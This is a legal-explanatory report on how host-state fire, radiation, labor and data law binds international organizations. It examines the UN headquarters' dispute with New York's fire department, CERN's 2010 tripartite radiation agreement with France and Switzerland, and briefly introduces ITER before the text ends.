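# How local safety, environmental, labor, data-protection and AI law applies inside international organizations

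## Finding out which local law binds an international organization

An international organization is a body that states create by treaty, with its own organs and a legal personality that lets it sign contracts, own buildings and employ people in its own name. Examples include the United Nations, CERN (the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva) and the European Patent Organisation. Each has to operate in some country, called the host state, whose fire codes, radiation limits, labor statutes and privacy laws bind everybody else there. How far those laws apply to the organization is an old question. It would arise again for a treaty-created developer, a proposed international organization that would train and run advanced AI models.

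An international organization and its host country usually sign a headquarters agreement (also called a seat agreement or status agreement), a treaty that sets out the organization's legal position in that country. Often there is also a wider treaty among all the organization's members. For the UN, this is the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which UN lawyers call the General Convention.

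These treaties give the organization two protections. Immunity from jurisdiction means that nobody can sue or prosecute it in national courts unless it agrees. Inviolability means that national officials can't enter its buildings or archives unless it agrees. Section 2 of the General Convention grants the UN immunity from "every form of legal process", and section 3 makes its premises inviolable. Inviolability doesn't depend on who owns the building. *The Practice of the United Nations, the Specialized Agencies* (1967), a UN Secretariat study of how these rules had worked, written for the International Law Commission, reproduces a 1965 note on the UN's position that rented rooms had the same protection. Nearly all UN offices outside the United States and Switzerland were in rented rooms at the time.

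States grant all this because the organization works for all its members but is located on the territory of one. If the host's courts and police could act freely there, the host could direct the organization's work. The UN came close to that in 1952–53, when US authorities sought fingerprints and questionnaires from its American staff under a presidential executive order. The Secretary-General let them take the prints in the UN building and hold interviews in staff offices. He defended this on grounds of speed, convenience and morale. Critics in the General Assembly replied that a host state should not use the organization's premises to enforce its internal laws.

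The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, gives the same reason in its newest work on the subject. *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee* (Fife, 2026) explains that draft guideline 9 first states the purpose of immunity, which is to protect an organization's independent and effective functioning, and then provides that the immunity "is to be respected".

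Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mr. Mario Oyarzábal on the Third Report*, told his fellow members of the Commission that most disputes between organizations and private parties arise under domestic law, yet immunity keeps private parties from suing in the courts best placed to apply that law. The organization can still sue in those courts. Development banks are the main exception to this immunity, since their treaties generally allow suits against them and name the courts where people may bring a case.

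### Three separate questions

In September 2008 New York City stopped its public schools from visiting the UN because the building was a fire risk. The New York Sun's *City Halts Public School Visits to U.N. Over Safety* described the UN as "outside the legal jurisdiction of its host country". Many people would put it that way, and the phrase runs three questions together:

- Does the local law apply to the organization at all?
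- May a national court hear a case about it?
- May an official enter the premises and enforce it?

Whether a local law applies, whether a court can hear a claim under it, and whether city officials can enforce it are separate questions. In December 2008, contractors remodeling Namibia's mission to the UN brought down a wall and did almost $400,000 of damage to the townhouse next door. NYN Media's *Which NYC Buildings Aren't Beholden to City Inspectors?* (2014) reports that the neighbor's insurer sued and Namibia pleaded sovereign immunity. The federal court rejected that defense, finding that the mission's alleged failure to protect the wall breached a duty under the city's building code, and the court of appeals agreed. The city had also fined the mission for earlier violations at the same site but had collected nothing.

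US law makes exceptions to the immunity of foreign states such as Namibia, but under Section 2 of the General Convention the UN is immune unless it waives its immunity. If the wall had belonged to the UN headquarters, the same building code would have applied, for reasons explained below, but the insurer could not have sued the UN without a waiver.

This distinction matters to treaty drafters because making an organization immune from suit does not exempt it from local law.

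### The test, in order

Six checks determine whether a local rule binds an organization, and with what effect. The order matters because an early answer can make later checks unnecessary.

1. **The founding treaty.** It may settle the point outright. Article 14 of the agreement that set up ITER, the fusion project in southern France, makes the organization observe host-state law in a list of fields that includes nuclear safety and environmental protection, as the ITER Organization's *Rules and regulations* sets out. More often the founding treaty only grants whatever immunities the organization's functions require. Article 105 of the UN Charter is of that type.
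2. **The headquarters agreement**, with any later agreement between the organization and the host, such as CERN's 2010 agreement with France and Switzerland on radiation. Look for a clause on applicable law, and keep it apart from the clauses on courts and on entry.
3. **Internal rules.** These are the binding regulations an organization adopts for itself. An internal rule displaces local law only if some treaty gives it that force, so there are two things to find out: whether the power exists, and whether the organization has used it on this subject.
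4. **The local statute's own scope.** A statute may leave international organizations out, or define "employer" or "owner" so that they fall outside. If it does, no treaty question arises.
5. **A duty to cooperate with local authorities.** Many immunity treaties contain one. It does not open a court or a door, though it may oblige the organization to see that people on its premises keep local rules.
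6. **A waiver.** The organization may have given up its immunity for a case, or for a class of cases in a contract or treaty. Consent to an inspection does the same job for inviolability.

Checks 1 to 4 answer the question whether the law applies. The last two concern what anyone can do about it.

### Fire and building rules at the UN headquarters in New York

The UN Charter does not mention fire codes and offers only a general grant of privileges and immunities in Article 105. The 1947 Headquarters Agreement between the UN and the United States is more specific. Under section 7(b), "the federal, state and local law of the United States shall apply" inside the headquarters district, except where that agreement or the General Convention provides otherwise. Section 7(c) gives American courts jurisdiction over what happens in the district, with the same exception. Because the General Convention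 gives the UN itself immunity, a New York court can hear a case about a fight between two visitors in the lobby, but it can hear a case against the UN only if the UN consents.

The third check is Section 8, which lets the UN make regulations for the district as far as the full execution of its functions requires them. An American law that conflicts with such a regulation stops applying there to the extent of the conflict. If the United States objects, the dispute goes to arbitration under the agreement. Until it is settled, the UN's regulation prevails over local law to the extent that the UN claims the two are inconsistent, which gives the UN a considerable advantage.

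It has used the power sparingly. The UN Secretariat counted three regulations by 1967, none of them later than 1952:

- Regulation 1 makes the UN's own social security system the only source of obligations to staff for the risks of their service.
- Regulation 2 lets the Secretary-General decide what qualifications professionals in the district need, on condition that doctors and nurses hold a qualification from their own or another country.
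- Regulation 3 puts the opening hours of services and shops under schedules that the Secretary-General fixes.

In 1986 the UN General Assembly capped the damages that people can recover for acts in the UN Headquarters district in New York. Reinisch's *Third report on the settlement of disputes* (2025) cites the cap as an example of an organization modifying host-state law that would otherwise apply.

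None of these regulations covers fire safety, and none could displace local fire rules, because the last sentence of section 8 preserves "the reasonable application of fire protection regulations of the appropriate American authorities". The word "reasonable" leaves room for argument over whether those rules can require an expensive retrofit of an old tower. The 1947 agreement makes no similar exception for building rules in general. A city requirement on elevators or room sizes applies under section 7(b), but the UN could override it by regulation if it could show that its functions required this.

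The fourth check is whether the city's own codes apply, and New York officials have consistently said that they do. *Embassies, Diplomatic Missions & Consulates* (Smith, 1984), a memorandum from the buildings commissioner to his borough superintendents, relayed the conclusion that the zoning resolution and the Building Code apply to construction by foreign countries, including their missions to the UN. City officials have said the same about the UN headquarters. However, a statute's own wording can limit its reach. In the 1950s, city police arrested picketers outside the headquarters' main entrance after the UN complained, and a magistrate convicted them, relying in part on American duties under the Headquarters Agreement. New York's highest court reversed the convictions because the picketers' conduct did not meet the state penal law's definition of disorderly conduct, and the treaty did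 not broaden that definition.

The fire code therefore applies, but section 9 restricts its enforcement. Federal, state and local officers may enter the district on official business only with the Secretary-General's consent and on conditions he has agreed to. The saving clause for fire rules limits only section 8, so it gives inspectors no right of entry.

The fifth check leads to section 21 of the General Convention, which obliges the UN to cooperate at all times with the authorities of member states to facilitate the proper administration of justice, secure the observance of police regulations and prevent abuse of privileges. The duty is of limited use to a fire marshal because it appears in the article on officials, and so most naturally concerns staff conduct, and because it carries no penalty. It does imply that such regulations apply to the organization's people, since the organization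 could hardly have a duty to secure the observance of regulations that did not.

The last step is to check whether the organization has waived its immunity. A waiver of the UN's immunity must be express and for a particular case, and under section 2 it never extends to execution. The UN Secretariat explained that even after losing a lawsuit, the UN has discretion over how it complies. Consent to entry has been more common than waiver. In July 1949, the Secretary-General gave city inspectors general permission to enter the unoccupied parts of the headquarters site during construction, to check that the builders were taking the precautions required by local safety law. He asked only that they report violations to him so that he could have them corrected.

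After moving in, however, the UN generally refused to let local authorities inspect fire alarms, elevators and escalators, especially when the authorities claimed a right to come at any time. Its own maintenance and security staff inspected the equipment instead. The UN made a few exceptions for equipment it could not test itself, such as a window-washing machine. According to the Secretariat's study, this arrangement ensured that the substantive safety conditions "were fully met".

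The UN reached that conclusion from its own inspections, and later events did not support it. Some years after the September 2001 attacks, the city's Fire Department asked to inspect the premises. The UN took nine months to agree, according to NYN Media, and the inspectors then found more than 800 violations (866, according to Insurance Journal in 2007). In a letter of October 30, 2007, Mayor Michael Bloomberg complained that the UN had corrected only 20 percent of them. The UN's head of management replied that the figure was 40 percent. Bloomberg set deadlines for early 2008, demanded more smoke detectors among other changes, and threatened to end school visits.

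In September 2008 he carried out the threat. By then the UN had fixed many of the faults but had delayed "or put off indefinitely" the most serious corrections, according to the city's letter, quoted in Fox News' *United Nations Building Deemed Unsafe for School Field Trips*. UN officials told The New York Sun that they had spent at least $3 million on the city's demands, money they expected to lose once a $1.9 billion renovation began. They had also confined public tours to the parts of the building with fire separation. The city's liaison, Marjorie Tiven, objected that the UN was valuing tourists' lives above those of employees upstairs.

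The two sides eventually reached an understanding. By 2014 the Fire Department was visiting every month and running drills with UN staff, and the building's alarms rang directly at the department. Previously, the UN had sent someone to check what had set off an alarm before calling the firefighters.

In this case, the city never went to court, collected a fine or closed a floor. It applied pressure through its control over its own schools and the embarrassment that using this control would cause. Because the fire code was binding, the city had a standard to measure the building against and grounds to insist on compliance. But the code did not give inspectors a right to enter, and section 9 caused the nine-month delay. For local safety law to work inside such an organization, the agreement needs to include a right of entry as well as state which law applies.

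### Whether immunity leaves the law in place

New York is an easy case in one respect, because section 7(b) states which law applies, but many agreements don't. The UN Secretariat noted that the General Convention and the UN's agreement with Switzerland declare the premises inviolable but contain nothing on how the UN's control over them works. When an agreement doesn't specify the applicable law, lawyers disagree about the starting point.

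On one view, local law binds an organization like anyone else on the territory, and immunity only stops courts and officials from enforcing it. August Reinisch, the Vienna professor who led the Commission's work on organizations' disputes, draws the distinction behind this view. He wrote that the question of which law governs a dispute is "analytically distinct" from the question of which means exist to settle it. Immunity exempts an organization from the courts' power to adjudicate. The national law of the place where an injury happened usually governs the dispute, including when an organization is involved. The International Court of Justice drew a similar line in its 1999 opinion on the immunity of a UN human rights expert, treating immunity from legal process and compensation for damage as separate matters.

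The Commission's draft guidelines are consistent with this view. They require organizations that enjoy immunity to provide appropriate ways to settle disputes with private parties, which would make little sense if private parties had no legal claims. Fife stressed that the drafting committee did not mean to imply a duty to waive immunity or to open the national courts. The Commission adopted the guidelines on first reading on May 29, 2026, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026). Reinisch had advised the Commission against broad recommendations on applicable law, so its work lends authority to the distinction but leaves open how much local law applies.

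The other view is based on the nature of the organization. Its classic statement is *The Proper Law of International Organisations* (1962) by C. Wilfred Jenks, a British lawyer who spent his career at the International Labour Organization and later headed it. A company's internal affairs follow the law of the country that incorporated it, but no single country incorporated an international organization, so international law must govern its internal affairs. That law consists of the organization's treaty, the rules it makes under that treaty, and general principles. On this view, local law never applies to staff relations or the working of the organs, so immunity isn't needed to block it there.

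UN practice solidly supports Jenks's position, at least for staff. UN employment contracts formed part of a growing body of international administrative law, independent of national systems, and the UN's administrative tribunal largely avoided referring to national law when it interpreted them. Reinisch agrees that internal staff rules usually govern staff disputes. Some of the practice also covers dealings with outsiders. In 1958 a company refused to appoint an arbitrator in a contract dispute with UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The International Chamber of Commerce appointed the Paris professor Henri Batiffol as arbitrator, and he held that the arbitration clause was binding under public international law and did not have to be based on any national law. Today the UN's standard contract is governed by its own terms, not by national law.

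The boldest application came from New York State's Attorney General, after the State Liquor Authority asked in 1951 whether its licensing law covered the UN buildings. He accepted that the district remained under the state's general political jurisdiction, but concluded that the liquor law was "not applicable as against the United Nations" because asserting it would hamper the UN in its functions. No UN regulation on the subject existed, so he based the exemption on the UN's functions alone, although section 8 already offered a procedure for creating exemptions. He gave little reasoning for this step and called the result "self-evident". The General Assembly settled the question in February 1952 by approving Regulation 3, which barred further requirements on services in the district without the Secretary-General's approval.

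More recently, Veber (2024) reached a similar result from the opposite premise in *International Organizations and AI-Supported Humanitarian Aid*. She examined the World Food Programme's use of biometric and AI systems and concluded that its internal rules mainly govern them, because immunity prevents the enforcement of national and EU data and AI law, whether or not the activity falls within that law's scope. This seems to describe accurately what an aid recipient can rely on in practice, but it does not show that national and EU law do not apply. That distinction matters when someone other than a national court or regulator has to decide whether they apply.

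The two views often lead to the same result. Under both, staff rules govern a dispute over a UN salary, and a pedestrian hit by an organization's car has a claim under local law. The results differ for activities on the premises that also affect people outside, and for subjects the organization has made no rule about.

Suppose a fire breaks out in a stairwell that lacks the doors the city code requires. The headquarters agreement does not specify which law applies, and the organization has no fire standard of its own. If local law binds the organization, it must follow the city code, including any stricter requirements the city later adopts. If building management counts as an internal matter, there is no fixed standard until the organization writes one. An arbitrator hearing an injured visitor's claim would judge fault by the code in the first case and by some general notion of care in the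 second. Waiving immunity would not change which law applies, because a waiver only lets a judge apply the law that already governed the stairwell. If the code did not apply, the visitor could sue but could not rely on it.

The host state's options also depend on the agreement. If the agreement makes local law binding, a persistent violation breaches the treaty, and the host can take the dispute to whatever arbitration the agreement provides. If local law does not apply on the organization's premises, the host can ask for improvements or try to renegotiate.

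For the headquarters in New York, the text favors the first view. If internal matters automatically fell outside local law, section 7(b) would be odd and section 8 nearly pointless. The UN's own regulations also support this view, since the stated purpose of Regulation 1 was to avoid multiple obligations from "the possible application of overlapping laws". But the agreement also accommodates Jenks's concern by letting the organization take over a subject by making a rule about it. Suppose the stairwell fire happened at the headquarters and hurt both a visitor and a UN clerk. The visitor's claim would follow New York law, subject to the 1986 cap, while the clerk would have only the UN's social security scheme.

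## Radiation safety at CERN under rules that France and Switzerland recognize

CERN's accelerators bring beams of particles to very high energies and collide them with each other or with fixed targets. The collisions give off radiation and, over time, make nearby metal, air and cooling water slightly radioactive. Most of the radiation ends when the beam stops, but some machine parts stay radioactive for years and eventually become waste. An ordinary Swiss laboratory doing this work needs a licence from the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health (OFSP in French), which can revoke it. CERN has no such licence and writes its own radiation rules, which the French and Swiss authorities recognize under the tripartite agreement, a treaty that CERN, France and Switzerland signed in 2010.

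French and Swiss radiation law mostly doesn't apply to CERN directly, but officials from both countries visit its installations every year under the treaty. This is nearly the reverse of the UN's situation in New York, where the local fire code applied but inspectors had no right to enter.

### One machine under two regimes

CERN's site began in Switzerland and has extended into France since 1965. Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), is a 27-kilometer underground ring that crosses the border. An older 7-kilometer ring, the Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS), feeds particles into it.

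Until 2011, three agreements governed radiation at CERN: a 1972 convention with France on radiation protection, a 1993 agreement with Switzerland on radiation protection, and a 2000 convention with France on the safety of the LHC and SPS. In these texts, radiation protection means limiting and tracking the doses people receive in normal operation. Safety is broader and covers how CERN designs, builds, runs and dismantles an installation to prevent accidents and limit their effects. Only France had a separate agreement on safety. In a 2010 article, *Radiation protection and radiation safety*, CERN's safety managers explained that the same activity fell under a different framework on each side of the border, which had become increasingly hard to work with.

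The imbalance had already appeared in the safety review of the LHC, which France ran and Switzerland relied on, although the machine lies partly under Swiss soil. Roy (2007), a safety specialist in CERN's accelerator department, described the review in a talk. CERN sent its safety documents to the French nuclear safety authority, ASN, which passed them to its technical institute, IRSN. IRSN and CERN exchanged questions and answers for more than two years, including about 300 pages of faxes. IRSN then presented its report to ASN at a meeting where CERN could reply. The safety report ran to 832 pages and the operating rules to another 135. The Swiss authorities followed the review closely, but they got their information from CERN or from the French.

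IRSN finished its review without making any formal recommendations, which Roy called a first. The volume of correspondence suggests that CERN had met most objections before the final meeting, rather than that the review was gentle. Roy asked whether CERN had conceded "too much, too easily". He thought not, because this was not a commercial negotiation and agreeing on safety was good.

He was warier about the legal side. Roy's position was that national laws did not apply to CERN and that the 2000 convention made France and CERN equal partners, though he admitted that its wording contradicted this. He advised international organizations never to waive their rights, for example by accepting a national licensing scheme. He also complained that people still asked what the requirements were for an *installation nucléaire de base*, the French category of licensed nuclear sites, to which CERN does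 not belong. (ITER accepted exactly such a licence.)

A working group of CERN, ASN and OFSP took about 18 months to negotiate a replacement. When CERN (2010) asked its Council, the governing body of its member states, to approve the draft, it said the installations need a single set of rules because they are technically a single entity. ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010) listed four changes: the agreement gave both host states a common legal basis for controlling CERN, covered safety and radiation protection together, applied to all of CERN's present and future installations, and formalized regular three-way meetings. It took effect on September 16, 2011, as ASN's *Protection against ionising radiation and the safety of CERN’s facilities* (2011) announced. Switzerland published the binding version, which is in French, as *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral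 suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2011).

### CERN writes the rules and the authorities recognize them

Under Article 4, CERN must draw up rules and take the measures needed to guarantee radiation protection and safety from an installation's design to its dismantling. Article 1 sets best practice as the standard, "taking into account" French and Swiss legislation, European law and international recommendations. This wording does not make national law binding. The French regulator, called ASNR since its 2025 merger with IRSN, likewise wrote in its report on 2025 that CERN is "not directly subject" to Swiss or French regulations but must follow best practice.

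National law comes back in through homologation. Article 2(d) defines this as written recognition by the authorities that CERN's rules give guarantees equivalent to those that would result from applying their own national regulations. CERN must submit its rules for homologation, and any substantial amendment to them. (The English draft of 2010 has "certification" for the same word.)

Under the definition, the authorities compare levels of protection, so a CERN rule may use quite different means from the national one. For example, the European road-transport rules for dangerous goods classify radioactive loads in ways that don't fit accelerator parts well, so CERN worked with the authorities to develop its own classification method that still complies with those rules. The authorities must also take into account CERN's operating needs and the protection of its interests when they judge equivalence.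 This gives CERN an argument that an ordinary licence applicant lacks whenever a national requirement would be expensive or slow.

CERN's radiation safety rules have to satisfy both France and Switzerland, so where the two countries' laws differ, the safest course is to meet the stricter one on each point. The agreement doesn't state this, but it follows from asking each country's authority to compare CERN's rules with its own regulations.

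The main limits on dose show what such rules contain. Radiation doses to people come in millisieverts (mSv), a unit weighted for the harm that different kinds of radiation do. People receive about 3 mSv a year from natural sources. Forkel-Wirth, Algoet and colleagues (2016), in *Mise en œuvre, au CERN, de la directive européenne sur la radioprotection*, set out the figures that CERN was using:

- For workers, a limit of 20 mSv a year, with a planning target (a "dose constraint") of 3 mSv.
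- For apprentices and students, less than 6 mSv a year.
- For an unborn child, less than 1 mSv. CERN went further in practice and kept pregnant women out of designated radiation areas altogether.
- For the public, 0.3 mSv a year, a limit specific to CERN, with a planning target of 0.01 mSv.

The public limit appears to be an example of equivalence, because Swiss regulators use the same 0.3 mSv for people who live near nuclear power plants.

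The agreement obliges the authorities to tell CERN about significant changes in national law, but it contains no explicit duty to amend a rule they have already homologated. Annex 1, a list of European and international texts to consider, originally listed a 1996 Euratom directive. In 2016, CERN was nevertheless incorporating that directive's 2013 successor into its own rules and preparing for a new Swiss radiation ordinance.

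That ordinance changed Swiss law, and CERN followed it in a rule written under its own powers. The change was a real burden because it lowered the level at which material counts as radioactive, from 1 becquerel per gram to 0.1 for cobalt-60 and from 10 to 0.1 for manganese-54, two substances that form in accelerator steel. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) CERN was then making about 11,000 radiation checks on material in a normal year and about 20,000 in a long shutdown. It developed software, described by Forkel-Wirth and colleagues, to calculate which radioactive substances a part should contain, based on where it stood in the machine and for how long. CERN could then determine whether the part was above the limit with a measurement of a few minutes. France and Switzerland later approved CERN's in-house simplified clearance method for parts with a negligible risk of activation.

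The agreement is thinner on what happens when they don't accept. It sets no deadline for homologation and attaches no consequence to a refusal.

### Meetings, visits and reports

France, Switzerland and CERN do most of their work under this system in tripartite meetings, where ASNR represents France, OFSP represents Switzerland, and CERN's safety unit represents CERN. They meet at least twice a year, and any of them can call a meeting. CERN presents its rules and safety documents, the two authorities approve its methods for calculating doses, and all three parties agree how to classify incidents. The approved minutes are the formal record of their decisions.

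The French and Swiss authorities also visit CERN. Each year they consult each other and propose dates and themes, and the parties settle the program at a tripartite meeting. They can bring their own experts. After every visit they send a follow-up letter, which may contain observations and requests, and CERN must respond to each one. Article 3.3 allows additional visits "if circumstances so dictate".

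This fixes the main fault of the New York arrangement, the lack of a right of entry, because CERN has agreed by treaty that the visits will take place. But it has not agreed to surprise inspections, and it knows the date and topic of every regular visit beforehand. The wording on additional visits leaves unclear whether the authorities can insist on one if CERN objects.

Between visits they rely on information from CERN. Each year CERN files a report on safety and radiation protection, an inventory of its radioactive waste and a summary of its sealed radioactive sources. It also sends environmental monitoring reports every quarter. Under Article 9 it must immediately declare any significant event, with reference to the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which runs from level 1 (an anomaly) to level 7 (a major accident).

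CERN also runs a dosimetry service that monitors everyone on the site who is likely to receive a radiation dose, including contractors, and sends the results to France and Switzerland for their national dose registers. The weakness of this arrangement is that the employer does the measuring. Article 5 addresses this by requiring the authorities to accredit the service, and CERN tells its neighbors that Switzerland has done so.

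### Where national law still governs

The agreement does not hand everything to CERN's rules. The dividing line depends mostly on whether radioactive material leaves the site.

| Subject | Rules that apply | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Import and export of radioactive material | French or Swiss law | The national authority issues a permit and takes the other country's permits into account |
| Movement within the site | CERN's own procedures | CERN alone |
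| Transport between CERN sites by public road | European dangerous-goods rules, with exemptions | CERN writes a rule, and the authorities homologate it |
| Disposal of radioactive waste | French or Swiss law | All three parties approve the route |
| Releases to air and water | CERN's rules | CERN calculates the impact with methods that the authorities have approved |

Import permits regulate more of what happens on the site than the table suggests, because they also set rules for holding and handling the material, based on the risk that it could spread. A French or Swiss official acting under national law can therefore set conditions on how a CERN technician stores a radioactive source. CERN may still move the source around its site "under its exclusive responsibility".

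The host states have the most leverage over CERN on radioactive waste, because CERN has no repository of its own and relies on theirs. CERN must prepare a waste study that assigns each type of waste to a disposal route and divides the burden fairly between the two countries by quantity, radioactivity and toxicity. According to OFSP's *Radioprotection et surveillance de la radioactivité en Suisse*, its report on 2024, the updated study lists the waste already in storage and estimates what will be produced over 20 years. ASN and OFSP examined it in detail and formally approved it at the end of 2024. The updated study lowered the estimate of how much CERN waste will need burial in the planned deep repository, a figure Switzerland needs for its planning.

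All of this concerns ionizing radiation only. Chemical pollution and building permits follow other arrangements.

### One new installation, step by step

If CERN builds an underground hall where a proton beam strikes a metal block to produce other particles, the hall will need thick shielding, filtered ventilation and a plan for the block once it is too radioactive to touch. Annex 2 of the agreement lists the documents involved, and Articles 3 and 4 assign responsibilities for them.

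1. **Design.** CERN prepares an impact study, which estimates the effect on people and the environment, and a preliminary safety file, which describes the hall as designed. It must calculate doses by methods that the authorities have already approved.
2. **First examination.** ASNR, OFSP and their technical advisers study the documents before the next tripartite meeting. There they make observations and requests, and CERN responds. If they think the ventilation would release too much activated air, this is the cheapest moment to raise it.
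3. **Before the first beam.** CERN submits a full safety file and the rules for operating the hall. It also has to update its waste study and emergency plan for the whole site.
4. **Homologation.** The authorities compare the file and the rules with the guarantees that their own regulations would give. They may visit the hall as part of this. If they are satisfied, they recognize the documents in writing.
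5. **After commissioning.** Once CERN has answered the observations and the hall is running, it provides a definitive safety file and updated operating rules.
6. **Later changes.** If CERN wants to double the beam power, it has to send an updated safety file before making the change and revise the documentation afterward. Dismantling starts the process again, with a new impact study and a preliminary file for the closure.

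The LHC's documents passed through similar stages before the agreement existed. Roy described them as versions of one report that showed the machine first as designed, then as built and finally as operated. Half of the report described the site and the machine and listed the risks. The other half set out the case that CERN had those risks under control, with chapters on waste, the impact of normal operation and worst-case scenarios.

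CERN must submit the safety file before commissioning, but the agreement does not require it to wait for homologation before switching on the beam. Under a licensing system, the operator may not start until the regulator approves. At CERN, the authorities would have to rely on the organization's willingness to wait, or on the pressure described below.

Two current cases show these stages. The Future Circular Collider, a proposed ring about 90 kilometers around, is at the first stage. CERN presented the first parts of its radiation studies to OFSP and ASN in 2024, under the tripartite agreement. The CERN Council is due to decide on construction in 2028, and operation would begin in the mid-2040s, so the authorities are seeing the design while it is still cheap to change.

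The other case is EAR1, an experimental area where scientists expose samples to a beam of neutrons. In 2024 the two authorities visited it as part of examining its safety file, which they still had to homologate. All of CERN's installations ran that year, according to OFSP's *Radioactivité de l’environnement et doses de rayonnements en Suisse*. This confirms that an installation can operate while homologation is pending, but EAR1 is an existing facility, and CERN might handle a new one differently.

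### What the authorities can do when CERN disagrees

OFSP also regulates particle accelerators at the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss national research center. It licenses them, and its inspections can lead to binding corrective measures. If those fail, it can issue formal orders, open proceedings that lead to fines and finally withdraw the licence. At CERN, OFSP makes observations and requests. CERN has to respond, but the agreement doesn't oblige it to comply.

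If the authorities asked for another meter of concrete around the new target hall and CERN replied that its calculations showed no need, the authorities could refuse homologation, which would leave CERN unable to claim that its protection matches national standards. They could also raise the matter again at the next meeting. After that, they would have to use the dispute procedure in Article 12. The parties first try to settle the dispute amicably. If they fail, it goes to the President of the CERN Council, who may attempt a settlement or put it to the Council. The last resort is a single arbitrator under rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, a body in The Hague that administers disputes involving states and international organizations.

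CERN's governing body, on which France and Switzerland both sit, handles the second stage. The third stage, arbitration, is independent. An arbitrator could presumably decide whether the thinner shield gives guarantees equivalent to French and Swiss law, because that question concerns how the agreement applies. This makes the agreement different from a purely voluntary code. But arbitration would be slow, and the agreement doesn't settle whether the hall may run in the meantime.

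Article 10 preserves each state's right to take "appropriate measures" in the interest of its security, which may include asking CERN to suspend operation of its installations. This is only a request, though the phrase "appropriate measures" leaves room for something stronger. The right comes from CERN's 1955 headquarters agreement with Switzerland and its 1965 status agreement with France, and either state can use it without the other's consent or an arbitrator's ruling. Because it covers the security of the country, it is much better suited to an emergency such as a threatened release of radioactivity than to a dispute over a meter of concrete.

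The host states have practical leverage as well. CERN needs their permits to import and export radioactive material, and it needs their repositories for its radioactive waste. If it fell out with both regulators, the waste would accumulate because CERN would have nowhere to send it. CERN can argue that its duty to cooperate with the host states extends only as far as the treaty provides. All three parties have promised to apply the agreement in good faith and in proportion to the risks.

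Any party can withdraw, but only with three years' notice. The notice period protects CERN and its neighbors by preventing either a government from ending the arrangement abruptly after a serious incident or CERN's management from quickly ending oversight. Because the 2010 agreement repealed the three older ones, withdrawal would leave only the general headquarters and status agreements in place.

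CERN is therefore bound by a treaty that provides for arbitration, which is more than self-regulation. But the French and Swiss regulators can't order it to do anything in an ordinary safety dispute. The system works as long as CERN wants their approval, and CERN has strong reasons to want it because it plans to build a much larger machine under the same two countries.

### The record so far

*Ionising radiation*, a chapter of the 2023–2024 environment report that CERN released in November 2025, puts the 2024 dose to any member of the public living nearby below 0.01 mSv. The legal limit in both France and Switzerland is 1 mSv a year from all regulated sources. OFSP's monitoring report puts the maximum dose below 0.007 mSv, which is less than people receive from natural sources in a single day.

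This figure comes from a chapter that CERN staff wrote for the Swiss report. They calculated the figure from radiation readings at the fence and measured releases to air and water, using models of how the releases spread. Its accuracy therefore depends heavily on the quality of the models, which the French and Swiss authorities reviewed and endorsed in April 2023.

OFSP also checks the surroundings independently, with a University of Geneva department. In 2024 it occasionally found traces of short-lived radioactive substances from CERN in the air. The iodine-131 it detected amounted to less than 0.015 percent of the legal limit for air. Soil, plants, and the water and sediment of a nearby stream did not differ from those at reference sites unaffected by CERN. These checks make a large release hard to hide, but they don't reproduce the dose calculation.

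CERN's own network had 131 monitoring stations in 2024, 35 of them for stray radiation. That year, the network was sensitive enough to detect a small new effect in which some neutrons from the ATLAS experiment, 100 meters underground, escaped up the access shafts and scattered off the air back to the ground.

CERN aims to keep the public dose below 0.02 mSv a year until 2030, while its physics program expands. That is twice the 0.01 mSv planning target its radiation specialists listed in 2016. Both figures are small, but the change shows how much discretion CERN has over the margin between the actual dose and the 0.3 mSv limit.

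Low doses are weak evidence that homologation works as well as a licence, though. The Paul Scherrer Institute, which needs licences, caused a dose below 0.004 mSv in 2024. It shares a tighter limit of 0.15 mSv with a neighboring waste store. CERN's result is so close to the institute's, and both are so far under their limits, that either kind of oversight could have produced them. Accelerators also pose less danger to the public than reactors do. A beam that drifts off course triggers an automatic shutdown almost at once, which stops the release of short-lived gases.

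The figures for workers are older but more detailed. Forkel-Wirth and colleagues published the doses of everyone CERN monitored from 2006 to 2015. Nobody reached 5 mSv in any of those years, and the annual limit is 20 mSv. In 2006, 60 of 5,990 people received 1 mSv or more, and in 2015 only 2 of 9,814 did. Doses were highest in 2014, when all the accelerators were shut down for major work and people spent more time near parts that had become radioactive. Even then, 148 of 9,580 people reached 1 mSv, and one exceeded the 3 mSv target.

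The number of people with doses at or above 1 mSv had already fallen to 37 in 2007, four years before the tripartite agreement took effect, so the agreement should not be credited with the improvement. CERN's latest environment report says only that most radiation workers register a dose of zero and that doses stay well below the limits.

The French and Swiss regulators made two joint visits to CERN in 2025, one on the systems that control access to radiation areas and the other on emergency management, which included an exercise. The French regulator, ASNR, found the practices satisfactory. In 2024, inspectors looked at two installations where CERN irradiates test samples. They praised its handling of work in areas with fairly high residual radiation and its efforts to have machines insert and remove the samples.

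CERN gets two visits a year, far fewer than nuclear power plants in the surrounding region. ASNR (2026) reported that its Lyon division carried out 131 inspections at four plants there in 2025, or about 33 per plant. Some of the difference is reasonable, because a reactor holds far more radioactive material than an accelerator and Article 11 calls for an approach in proportion to the risks. But CERN is a very large site, with dozens of places where it has to monitor releases. Two visits on themes agreed in advance can only sample it, so the accuracy of CERN's own reports matters more than it would at an ordinary licensed site.

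Declared events would be a good test of those reports, but little information about them is public. ASNR counted 27 events at INES level 1 in its regional summary for 2025. Neither its account of CERN for that year nor CERN's chapter on radiation gives a count of events. Readers can't tell from them how many events CERN declared, if any, or how quickly it acted on the requests in the follow-up letters. The agreement requires CERN to tell the authorities about events, but it doesn't require anyone to publish them.

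## Nuclear sites under a national licence or an internal regulator

ITER is a fusion experiment under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France. Its tokamak will use magnets to hold a ring of extremely hot gas inside a steel vacuum vessel. In the gas, two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, will fuse and release energy. The target is 500 megawatts of fusion power for 400 seconds. Tritium is radioactive, and neutrons from the reaction will make the surrounding metal radioactive too, so the site needs heavy shielding and a plan for its waste.

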